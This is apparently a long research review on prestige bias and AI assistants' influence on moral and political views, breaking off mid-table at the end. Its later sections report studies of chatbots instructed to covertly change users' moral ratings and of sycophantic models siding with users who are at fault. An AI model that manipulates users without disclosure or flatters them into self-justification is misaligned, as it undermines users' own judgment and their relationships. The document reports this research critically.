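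Players favored reputations in the matching topic more than the scores justified. For geography and languages, a player's total score in the first round predicted later performance on the topic at least as well as their earlier score on that topic did, probably because the total came from four times as many questions. Players may therefore have trusted all-round reputations too little.

In *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, Brand and Mesoudi (2019) studied existing groups in Cornwall, including chess clubs, sports teams, bands and businesses, because strangers in an online quiz have no history together. In thirty groups of five, each person took a general-knowledge quiz alone, and then the group discussed the same questions for ten minutes to agree on joint answers. Each member then voted secretly for someone to play a bonus round for the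 group, with a £500 prize for the best group. Finally, members rated each other on a prestige scale, with statements such as "members of your group respect and admire him/her".

People with high prestige ratings tended to be well liked, older or already in a position such as team captain, but quiz scores did not predict prestige. Members tended to vote for people who had scored well when answering alone, although nobody had seen the scores, and above all for people they thought had influenced the discussion. Prestige did not predict who won the vote. Women were less likely than men to be chosen, even though they scored just as well.

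Brand and Mesoudi suggest that prestige from chess or rowing may not transfer to a quiz. But the members had also just spent ten minutes hearing what everyone knew, which gave them a better cue than prestige. Either reason alone could explain the result, and the study cannot separate them. Holding a vote before the discussion would test whether people choose the team captain when they know nothing else.

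These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that Fijian villagers were keener to learn about fishing from the best yam grower. However, the villagers reported whom they would go to, while the quiz recorded whom people copied. Fishing and yam-growing may also draw on similar knowledge and habits, whereas the researchers picked quiz topics that were as unlike each other as possible and labelled them clearly. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan suggest that prestige could carry over from one subject to another more easily when people do not know where the boundary between them lies. For example, someone unfamiliar with science might ask a biologist about physics, but a physicist would not.

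### How much prestige matters beside content

A quiz player who doesn't know the answer can judge a suggested one by little except who gave it. Norms usually come with something else to judge them by, such as a story, a reason or a threat. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024), a review of experiments on cultural evolution, notes that people retelling stories tend to preserve negative information better than positive, and social information better than other kinds. Such preferences also influence which norms people copy, and they can work against the effect of prestige.

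*Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared the two biases directly. In the study, 163 people in Britain and the United States listened to two invented creation stories, each a little over five minutes long. One speaker had a high-prestige accent, Received Pronunciation (the traditional "BBC" accent), and the other had a low-prestige accent from the English West Country or the inland American South. After each story, the listeners played a memory game for about five minutes and then retold the story. The researchers divided the stories into small units of meaning and counted those that appeared in the retellings.

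People recalled about 14% of the units. A prestigious accent raised the odds of recalling a unit by a factor of 1.16 (95% interval 1.11 to 1.22), which would raise a 14% chance of recall to about 16%. Content had much larger effects. Information about survival raised the odds by a factor of 1.86, and events that break the rules of biology raised them by a factor of 7.56.

Moral content, which included statements about acceptable behaviour, had no reliable advantage in recall. The accent clearly affected recall only for everyday social details and for sentences with none of the attractive features the researchers were studying. Berl and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on prestige when the content gives them little reason to remember it. Much ordinary advice, such as "Decline early and send a kind note", is not memorable, so who said it might matter more than it would for a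 tale about a monster. But the experiment measured memory, and people can remember a rule without agreeing with it.

An experiment with more controversial content found that neither a source's prestige nor the relevance of its expertise reliably affected how well participants recalled arguments. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2020), in *Prestige does not affect the cultural transmission of novel controversial arguments*, gave 192 British participants arguments for and against replacing school textbooks with tablets. The arguments came from sources with high prestige and relevant expertise, high prestige but no relevant expertise, or neither. Each participant recalled the arguments, and the researchers passed that version to the next person in a chain of four. This is one of the few tests to use a question about what people ought to do, and its result goes against the theory. Because it again measured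 recall, it doesn't show whether a prestigious name made anyone agree.

Even when prestige has an effect, more ordinary influences can outweigh it. In *Context congruence* (2023), participants were more likely to pass on a version of something if they had learned it from an expert, and also if they had learned it in the same context they were now in. In simulations fitted to the results, context had a stronger influence than prestige.

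Prestige may influence people more when they care about the subject. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe an experiment by Verpooten and Dewitte, who showed portraits of women to art experts and laypeople, and told some of them that the pictures belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Laypeople preferred the more attractive faces and paid little attention to the museum. Experts appreciated the pictures more when told they belonged to the museum, apparently because they admired the artists more. Judgments about art have no correct answer, so they are closer to norms than answers to geography questions are. The result also suggests that experience does not always protect people from the influence of prestige. Jiménez and Mesoudi argue that people use prestige when a judgment is both difficult and important to them, and that laypeople had no particular reason to care what an expert would think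 of a portrait.

Outside the laboratory, *Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers* (Niitsuma, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) attributes the spread of some online posts to the prestige of the people who share them. Influencers also have large audiences, so exposure is a more serious alternative explanation here than in an experiment that shows everyone the same text.

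### An adviser consulted on everything

These experiments raise the question of whether prestige earned in one subject influences people in another when they consult an assistant on every subject. Unlike the people in the quizzes, an assistant has no visible speciality. It gives advice on tax, rashes and weddings under the same name, and users can't see how often others followed its advice on each. The closest equivalent in the experiments is the number of times others had copied someone across all topics. Players preferred this total to a reputation in a different topic, but stopped using it when they could see reputations in the relevant one. By analogy, on a question about families, an assistant's general reputation should matter most to people who don't know anyone with a reputation for good judgment about families, while people who do should turn to that person instead.

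The analogy holds only if people treat family duty and tax as separate subjects. The quiz labelled each question, which made the boundaries obvious, but a conversation with an assistant can move from the cost of a flight to whether the user owes it to a cousin to buy the ticket.

On moral questions, people have no scores to give them a better cue than prestige, and neither did earlier users. People who consult an assistant about weddings because others do are therefore in much the same position as the quiz players whose group had copied by random ID number.

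Whether people in that position follow the crowd is crucial, but the evidence is poor. Brand and colleagues' players may have used the copying counts even when the counts were uninformative, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell. Morgan and colleagues' participants did rely on nearly uninformative prestige, but they had to copy somebody. A person with a wedding invitation can ignore everybody's advice, as the quiz players usually did.

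People may also have cues for judging moral advice that a quiz does not provide. They can consider the reasons for the advice, compare it with their own sense of right and wrong, and imagine how their relatives would react. If those cues influence people as much as the content of the creation stories did, prestige will have only a small effect. The cues are less useful on unfamiliar questions, where people have few intuitions and no custom to consult, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold a dead relative's voice messages from the rest of the family.

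The experiments do not test norms directly. The item that most resembles a norm is the made-up word in the first experiment with children, because the correct name for an object is whatever other people call it. It was also the only item on which children did not tend to follow the watched adult. With 23 children, that could easily be chance. A real difference would make sense, though, because a learner who wants to fit in needs to know what most people do, and one admired person may not be typical.

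Jiménez and Mesoudi report a field study of a real norm, the Fijian food taboos for pregnant and breastfeeding women. Most women learned the taboos from mothers, grandmothers and mothers-in-law, but almost a quarter said they had learned some from a *yalewa vuku*, or wise woman, and almost a third from elders. Prestigious people therefore seem to have added to what families taught. But the study relied on what women remembered about their teachers, and a wise woman may have explained the rules better as well as being more respected.

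## Experiments that change who the adviser is said to be

Experimenters can separate respect for an adviser, such as the Fijian wise woman, from the quality of her explanations by changing the named source of a text. Experiments with AI advice have fairly consistently found that people say they respect a human expert more than an AI, especially on moral questions, but move about equally far towards the same advice whichever source is named. The evidence leans towards the name hardly mattering, rather than the two sources having similar standing in practice.

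### What a source label can test

If assistants have prestige, a text should influence readers more under ChatGPT's name than under an ordinary person's. Most experiments compare the AI with an expert instead, which is a harder test, since an assistant could have a lot of prestige and still have less than a professor of ethics. Some also include an unlabelled version, but readers then guess who wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 39% of readers of unlabelled messages thought a person had written them, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

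Participants also have to believe the label saying who gave the advice. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), a study of computing education, gave learners identical feedback and attributed it to either an AI or a human teaching assistant. Of the 50 people told it came from the human, 23 didn't believe it. When so many people disbelieve the label, the experiment will underestimate the label's effect.

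The more basic weakness is that a label on one text can't reproduce the experience of consulting an adviser regularly. The woman with the wedding invitation may have asked her assistant hundreds of questions before this one, and her trust in it comes partly from those. The name "ChatGPT" may remind a regular user of that history, but a label such as "an expert AI model" is probably a much weaker reminder.

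Changing the label also doesn't capture the prestige an adviser gains from how it writes. A confident manner and fluent prose are first-order cues in the text itself, which the experimenter keeps the same, so an assistant that gains standing from them will have the same advantage under every label.

### Policies, money and bad arguments

In July 2024, Gallegos and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans about one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Participants then read a message in favour of the policy and gave their opinion again. GPT-4o had written all the messages, but the researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed the result by 0.11 points compared with no label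 (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96), and support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that saying an AI wrote a message doesn't make it much more or less persuasive, at least for this sort of message. But both labels included the word "expert", so the experiment compared a machine and a human with the same claimed expertise. The messages also cited evidence and expert endorsements, which may have left little for the label to add, and even the human expert's name had no significant effect.

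Labels had more effect on ratings of financial advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) had 285 US adults read about people facing decisions over things like credit card debt and rate the advice they received. ChatGPT wrote one version of each piece of advice, and the researchers rewrote it in the styles of a certified financial planner and an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. They showed these versions with the right label, the wrong label or no label.

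Participants rated the AI-written advice higher under an expert label than with no label. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations (d = 0.47, usually considered medium-sized), both for overall quality and for how well the advice fitted the person's situation. These were only two of ten ratings, and the researchers call the analysis descriptive. Correctly labelling the advice as AI-written also raised its rating for fit by 0.40 standard deviations, so much of the expert label's effect on fit may come from having any label at all. The increase in overall quality is better evidence that the expert label itself helped, because the correct label had no significant effect on that rating.

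A second paper on the same experiment, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha's *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), analysed all 1,140 evaluations together. The expert label made participants think the source was more knowledgeable, while the AI label had no clear effect on any of the four kinds of judgment analysed. Writing style had broader effects than labels, and participants preferred the planner's style even when they saw no label. An assistant can imitate that style without a planner's training, so it could gain some of the planner's standing.

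The policy experiment had no label for an ordinary person. The closest label in the financial experiment was the online forum, which had no clear effect either. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing an AI label with one for an ordinary person. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that people should keep doing something because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels at all. The scores below are out of five.

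| Label | Trust in the commenter | Rated logic of the fallacious comments |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.06 | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.93 | 2.53 |
| None | 2.83 | 2.40 |

Participants rated comments with the AI label about as highly as comments with no label, so they do not seem to have penalised the AI. Instead, they favoured comments that they thought were mainly a person's work and were more forgiving of bad arguments in them. They also spent about three minutes less on the whole task, which suggests that they read less carefully. The labels made little difference to ratings of the sound comments.

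An anonymous member of the public did better than an AI, which is the opposite of what AI prestige would predict. But people don't consult a comment section the way they consult an assistant. Readers may expect comments to come from people who mean what they say, and they might not expect the same of a tax adviser.

### Moral advice with and without a name

People often like an AI's moral advice when they don't know where it came from. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, showed 404 people a reader's problem with one reply from ChatGPT and one from a columnist. Participants found ChatGPT's reply more balanced, complete and empathetic. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), American adults read explanations of why an act was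 or wasn't wrong, and rated GPT-4's above those of university students for virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. If readers did not know that an AI was involved, they were responding to the text itself, and prestige attached to AI cannot explain either result.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested what happens when readers know who wrote the advice. They took 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column, and had GPT-4 answer the same letters after seeing one of his replies as a guide to style. In a pilot study with hidden sources, participants chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 57% of the time. A panel of academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but the panel was too small for this to be distinguishable from an even split.

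The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups:

- One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time.
- Another group saw both pieces of advice with their sources and said which was more useful. They chose the AI's 46.8% of the time.
- The remaining group saw the same advice without the sources, and chose the AI's 53.7% of the time.

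The AI therefore scored about seven percentage points lower when the sources were named. Because both names appeared together, the experiment can't show whether readers marked the AI down or marked Appiah up. The larger rise, from 27.4% to 46.8%, is harder to interpret because the question also changed, from whom people would ask to which advice was more useful.

The 27.4% figure is still the most relevant to prestige, because prestige should influence whom people approach before they know what advice they will get. By that measure, a human expert has much more prestige than ChatGPT on ethical questions. But few people can take their family problems to a newspaper's ethicist, and the study did not ask whether participants would choose ChatGPT over a friend.

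Professional readers seem to favour experts too. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians read psychological advice from a Swedish newspaper column alongside advice from a GPT-4 chatbot. They couldn't tell which was which, but gave higher ratings to whatever they believed an expert had written. But the clinicians formed these beliefs themselves, so some may have judged an answer good first and then assumed an expert wrote it.

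### When trust and influence diverge

How highly people rate an AI adviser often doesn't match how far they move towards its view. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of moral advice in military decisions, people advised by a robot often questioned its moral authority. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one said. Some agreed with its advice anyway, but gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

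*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) measures both trust and influence. Its 1,269 American participants considered a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Before judging whether pushing him would be right, they read advice for or against it. The advice came from ChatGPT, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from a moral adviser. They also removed the reasons from half of the texts. The table gives the share of participants who thought it right to push the stranger.

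| Named adviser | Reasons given | After advice to push | After advice not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The advice had a large effect, but Krügel and colleagues found no significant difference between the two advisers or between advice with and without reasons. The moral adviser had slightly more influence in both comparisons. It also had more influence in the group's 2023 experiment, where the differences were 55 points for the adviser and 38 for ChatGPT. Human advisers may therefore have a modest advantage.

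Participants who followed the advice still rated ChatGPT lower than the moral adviser as a moral authority. On a scale from 0 to 6, ChatGPT averaged 2.8 and the moral adviser 3.2 when the advice came with reasons, and 2.3 and 2.8 when it did not. These averages exclude participants who rejected ChatGPT's advice because they did not respect it, so the true difference may be larger. If respect were the main source of influence, ChatGPT should have lagged further behind the moral adviser.

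Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma find it unpleasant and welcome any advice that gets them out of it. If so, a stranger's advice or a coin toss might have worked equally well. The experiment included neither, so it does not show how much of the effect depended on having a respectable adviser of some kind.

People may also follow advice because it suits them. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), people reported the result of a die roll and could profit by lying. Advice written by GPT-2, an early language model, made them more dishonest when it encouraged lying, even if they knew an AI had written it. Advice to be honest had no effect. Liu and Moore found in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* that people trusted an AI's moral verdict more, and were more willing to act on it, when it agreed with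 their existing beliefs.

These experiments measure what people think or do themselves, but a norm also depends on what they expect of others. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) gets closer to measuring this by letting participants pay to punish other people's choices. Participants punished selfishness less if the selfish person had received advice to be selfish, and more if that person had ignored advice to be generous. It made no difference whether an AI or a human had written the advice. So people may accept "the assistant said it was fine" as an excuse even if they have no particular respect for assistants.

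*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that participants were more favourable towards an AI that checks whether others follow moral rules than towards one that makes moral decisions. About a third of those considering the checking role mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, while about half of those considering moral decisions mentioned that each case is unique. Advice about a cousin's wedding seems closer to making a moral decision than to checking whether someone follows a rule.

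### What people say they use and trust

Surveys also show a difference between use and trust. Kapadia and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey of US adults who had looked for financial guidance in the previous year. Many had used several sources:

| Source of financial guidance | Share who used it |
|---|---|
| Internet research | 73% |
| Family | 35% |
| Professional advisers | 32% |
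| News, media or social media | 26% |
| Friends | 23% |
| AI tools such as ChatGPT or Claude | 18% |

AI tools were not far behind friends, but people had much less confidence in them than in professional advisers. In another cited survey, 51% of 4,000 US consumers said they had used AI for financial advice or information. This shows how much the figure depends on whom a survey includes and what it asks. Neither survey shows how people would rank AI on moral questions. Financial advice has recognised professionals, whereas the other sources of advice on family duty include parents, friends and clergy, whose authority does not rest on a qualification in the subject.

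### Advice over several conversations

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came closer to testing habitual consultation by giving each participant five conversations with the same assistant. The questions concerned physics, probability and other subjects with right answers. The researchers instructed some assistants to argue for the right answer in the first four conversations and others to argue for the wrong one. In one experiment, every assistant then argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation, on a question the participant had already answered correctly with great confidence.

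Participants adjusted their trust when they learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 67% of those whose assistant had always been right gave in to it, compared with 21% of those whose assistant had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which is not a significant difference. Trust tended to start high and fall only when participants found out that the assistant was wrong, rather than building up gradually as the researchers had expected.

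In another version, participants saw no argument, only a line stating which answer the assistant said was correct. In the final round, 17% of them gave up a correct answer they had been confident in. This looks like deference, but no participants saw the same line attributed to a human for comparison.

A further experiment compared assistants with human advisers. Participants followed the assistants 83% of the time and the human advisers 65% of the time. But the human advisers wrote their own messages, so the difference may come from the assistants writing more persuasive messages.

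Moral advice rarely comes with feedback, so if the woman with the wedding invitation starts out trusting her assistant, she may never get the kind of evidence that made Jones and colleagues' participants more careful. Her initial trust could reflect prestige, but it could equally come from years of mostly accurate answers.

### Whether an AI deserves deference

Whether people should defer to an AI is a separate question from whether they do. Philosophers call someone an epistemic authority for you if they are much better placed than you to find out the truth about a subject and can help you do so. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes a dispute over whether a machine could qualify. On one view, an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgments, which would rule out a system without beliefs. On the other, being reliably better informed is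 enough. Lange prefers the second view because some AI systems already fill the role, for example in reading medical scans.

Another dispute is about what deference should involve. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's judgment should replace your own reasons instead of being added to them. If a doctor is right more often than you are, mixing your own hunches with her diagnosis will tend to make you less accurate. Lange thinks this kind of deference is dangerous with AI, because a good record can make a system seem infallible and users cannot easily see what it has overlooked. If the system gives no reasons, users also give up their own without getting any to replace them.

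Lange therefore proposes that users treat an AI's output as one reason among others. They should normally give it a lot of weight where the AI has a well-established advantage, but less if the question is outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable, if it shows bias or repeated errors, if a comparable authority disagrees, or if they know something relevant that it probably did not consider. The wedding question meets at least two of these conditions, because the assistant has no established record on family duty and the woman knows things about her cousin that it probably did not consider.

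### Whether visible reasoning invites deference

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that people may defer to an AI without such grounds because of how its output looks. Many models produce intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and some products show users this text or a summary of it. The text often reads like a person working through a problem, but it may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

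Lack and colleagues argue in two steps. First, visible reasoning makes the system look like something that thinks, so handing over a judgment to it seems natural. Second, people don't defer to everyone who can think, so they must also believe that the system is superior, a belief encouraged by the old idea that machines are precise and objective. Lack and colleagues present no new data, but they point to medical studies in which explanations made clinicians give more weight to an AI's advice without necessarily making them better at spotting its mistakes.

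Experiments on moral advice give this argument mixed support. In Krügel and colleagues' study, participants rated ChatGPT higher for moral authority and plausibility when it gave reasons, as Lack and colleagues would expect, but giving reasons did not increase its influence.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that a supposed AI had more influence when it gave reasons for its answers. Their 165 participants in Russia judged 18 moral dilemmas, and on 12 of them the advice went against what most people think. Some participants heard the AI give only answers, which were actually recordings played by a hidden assistant. Others heard it add a sentence or two about ethical principles, and still others joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. According to the researchers, the AI swayed people considerably more when it gave reasons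 than when it didn't (d = 0.80), and about as much as the unanimous group did.

On the video call, however, 56% of people's spoken answers differed from what they wrote down privately, compared with under 3% among those who heard the AI give reasons. People on the call seem to have gone along with the group in public and kept their own opinions. Interviews suggested that hearing the AI's reasons also changed how people saw it. One participant who heard no reasons called it a "soulless machine", while others who did hear them thought it knew a lot about morality.

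Still, this study is small and its measure is confusing. Venerina and colleagues describe conformity as the distance from the answers of people who received no advice, but count a smaller distance as more conformity. Even if the result holds, the reasons may have worked because they were persuasive, not because they gave the AI more standing. Neither this experiment nor Krügel and colleagues' used a chain of thought. A direct test would show everyone the same answer and final justification, but show only some of them the intermediate reasoning.

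### How many others consult the assistant

These experiments changed who the adviser was or what it said, but none varied how many other people consult the AI. They therefore did not test second-order cues, meaning signs of how others treat the adviser, which give popular assistants their greatest advantage. An "expert AI model" that nobody has heard of lacks the prestige that comes from having many users.

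Experimenters could adapt the design of the quiz and dot-counting experiments, which showed participants how often others had copied each person. They could give everyone the same answer about the cousin's wedding, tell some that most people their age take family questions to this assistant, and tell others that hardly anyone does. Participants would then say whether staying away is acceptable and whether they think their relatives would agree.

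An assistant's popularity can also suggest what other people believe. Someone who hears that millions of people consult it may conclude that millions now share its view of weddings, and agree out of conformity. The experimenters would therefore have to tell both groups the same thing about what most people believe.

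## Experiments in which assistants change people's moral and political views

People who consult an assistant usually describe their situation, raise objections and get a reply to each. Experiments that allow this kind of exchange have found that assistants can change people's moral and political views, and that some of the change lasts for weeks or months. Few of these experiments vary the assistant's standing, but those that come closest to doing so suggest that its influence comes mostly from what it says and how much it says.

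In most of these experiments, the researchers told the assistant to change people's minds. Someone who asks an assistant about a cousin's wedding gives no such instruction. The results therefore show how much an assistant can change people's views when told to, which may be much more than it does by default.

### Chatbots that argue from rules or from consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one GPT-4o chatbot to argue as a deontologist, who judges acts by whether they break moral rules, and another to argue as a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much total well-being they produce. Asked whether to travel to a cousin's wedding, a deontologist might look for a duty to family or a promise to attend, while a utilitarian might weigh the cost of the trip against the cousin's disappointment.

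The main results come from 124 people who completed three sessions. In the first, they judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, saying whether a harmful act would be appropriate in each. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged each dilemma again afterward. The discussions averaged two or three exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks later, they judged all 20 alone once more.

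People may accept a harmful act because it saves more lives or because harming people doesn't bother them much, so counting how often they accepted such acts would not show what had changed. Lyu and colleagues separated the two reasons with a method called process dissociation. In half of the dilemmas, called incongruent, the harm brings a larger benefit, so rules and consequences favour different answers. In the other half, called congruent, a similar harm brings too little benefit to justify it, so rules and consequences both favour rejecting it.

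If C is the share of congruent dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm, and I is the share of incongruent dilemmas in which they reject it, their utilitarian score U and deontological score D are

U = C − I

D = I / (1 − U)

The method assumes that people decide by consequences with probability U, in which case they reject the harm only in congruent dilemmas. Otherwise, they reject it with probability D because it breaks a rule. This gives I = (1 − U)D and C = U + (1 − U)D, from which the two formulas follow.

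In a hypothetical example, Anna and Ben each reject the harm in five of the ten incongruent dilemmas, so they would get the same score on a simple count.

| | Congruent dilemmas rejected | Incongruent dilemmas rejected | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 |
| Ben | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 |

Anna pays attention to consequences and is also very reluctant to harm anyone. Ben often accepts harm even when it does little good. (The method breaks down for anyone with a U of exactly 1, because D would then require dividing by zero, and Lyu and colleagues had to leave out a few such people.)

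The next table gives the average scores in the experiment, on a standardised scale.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued from rules | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Argued from rules | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Argued from consequences | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Argued from consequences | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

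Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own principles and had no significant effect on the other score. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological score and 0.98 in utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. These effects are large for a single session. They were also specific to each chatbot's principles, so it is unlikely that talking about dilemmas had merely made participants more careful or more tolerant.

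It is less clear that participants had adopted a principle, because they judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and some may have remembered the answers they reached with the chatbot. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this, but new dilemmas would have been a better test.

The experiment can't show whether prestige mattered. Both chatbots were versions of the same system and presumably had the same standing with participants, so standing can't explain why they moved people in different directions. It could explain part of how far people moved, but testing that would require changing the source label. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the source might matter because people see a machine as having no hidden motives and so listen less defensively. That would be a different effect from prestige, since people can think an adviser is impartial without admiring it.

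### From dilemmas to policies

A moral view is hardly a norm if people apply it only to the cases they have discussed, so Lyu and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 274 Americans, to see whether the discussions affected views on subjects the chatbots had not been instructed to discuss. Some participants discussed the dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, and a control group judged them alone. Everyone then used a seven-point scale to rate 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership and the use of torture on terrorists.

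The chatbots changed people's moral scores much as before. The researchers then estimated each chatbot's indirect effect on support for each policy by multiplying how much the chatbot changed a moral score by how strongly that score was related to support for the policy. By this estimate, the rule-based chatbot reduced agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and willingness to vote for all of them. The largest reduction was about half a point, for abortion rights, and most were between 0.2 and 0.45 points. The chatbot that argued from consequences had no significant indirect effect on support for any policy.

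The policies that lost support do not all belong to one political side, so the shift was not to the left or right. Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that people anxious to avoid wrongdoing feel more responsible for a change they vote for than for leaving things as they are. People who think about consequences may still disagree about what those consequences would be, which could explain why the utilitarian chatbot had no consistent effect.

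But the second half of the calculation relies on a correlation. The researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots but not to moral scores, and people with high deontological scores may oppose new policies for other reasons. An indirect effect can also be significant even when the two groups support a policy equally overall. The result makes it plausible that moral arguments also affect political views, but a difference in policy support between the groups would be stronger evidence.

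### A chatbot that pushed ratings towards the middle

A smaller experiment found changes that also seemed to last two weeks, but its design makes them hard to interpret. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep.

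After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the researchers had told the chatbot to try to change the participant's rating without revealing this aim. For the other four, it talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one or the other at random if it was exactly 5.

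| Conversation | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The problem is that extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle even if nobody argues with the people who gave them. A rating reflects a person's settled view plus some chance, such as a passing mood or a careless reading of the question. Some people who give an 8 do so because chance raised their rating that day, and they will probably give a lower one next time. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. This is called regression to the mean, and it would nearly always have moved the ratings in the same direction as the chatbot pushed them.

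The steady average after unrelated conversations doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because it combines high ratings that may fall with low ratings that may rise. The researchers' overall measure of persuasion has the same weakness. When the chatbot had argued about an act, they counted any movement toward the chatbot's position as a success, but after an unrelated conversation, rises and falls cancelled out. Regression alone could therefore produce a difference between the two kinds of conversation.

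Teng and colleagues tried to rule this out by splitting the ratings from the unrelated conversations into high and low ones. Neither set changed significantly between the first and second ratings, whereas ratings did change when the chatbot had argued about the act. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, although participants could easily have remembered and repeated a number they had given five minutes earlier.

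The two-week results are weaker. By then, high ratings had fallen significantly even for acts participants had never discussed, as regression to the mean predicts. For low ratings, the later changes did not differ significantly between the acts the chatbot had argued about and the others. These checks compared the second rating with the third. A better check would compare the change from the first rating to the last for discussed and undiscussed acts that started with equally extreme ratings.

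The paper also describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, although the ratings straight after the conversations and two weeks later did not differ significantly. It reports the largest two-week effect inconsistently, as d = 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the results section. The changes in the ratings are easier to interpret, at about one and a half points towards strictness and two-thirds of a point towards leniency.

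Participants found the arguing chatbot no more likeable or convincing than the one that talked about pets. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. It also suggests that people did not need to be especially impressed by the chatbot to move towards its view. But the comparison chatbot never discussed the acts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of thinking about an act for five more minutes.

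Participants' views on how much the wrongdoer deserved punishment changed less consistently than their views on how immoral the act was. This matters because norms depend partly on people's willingness to enforce them. The chatbot also told strict people to be more lenient and lenient people to be stricter, so it was not spreading a single norm.

### Assistants that side with the user

Ordinary assistants tend to adapt to the user in the opposite way, by agreeing. The sycophancy study mentioned earlier, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Science, March 2026), measured this in 11 models. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned in 39% of cases. The models' endorsement rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. On forum posts whose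 readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average, ranging from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. The table shows how much higher or lower the flattered participants' ratings were than the other participants', on a seven-point scale.

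| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like replies | +2.04 | −1.45 |
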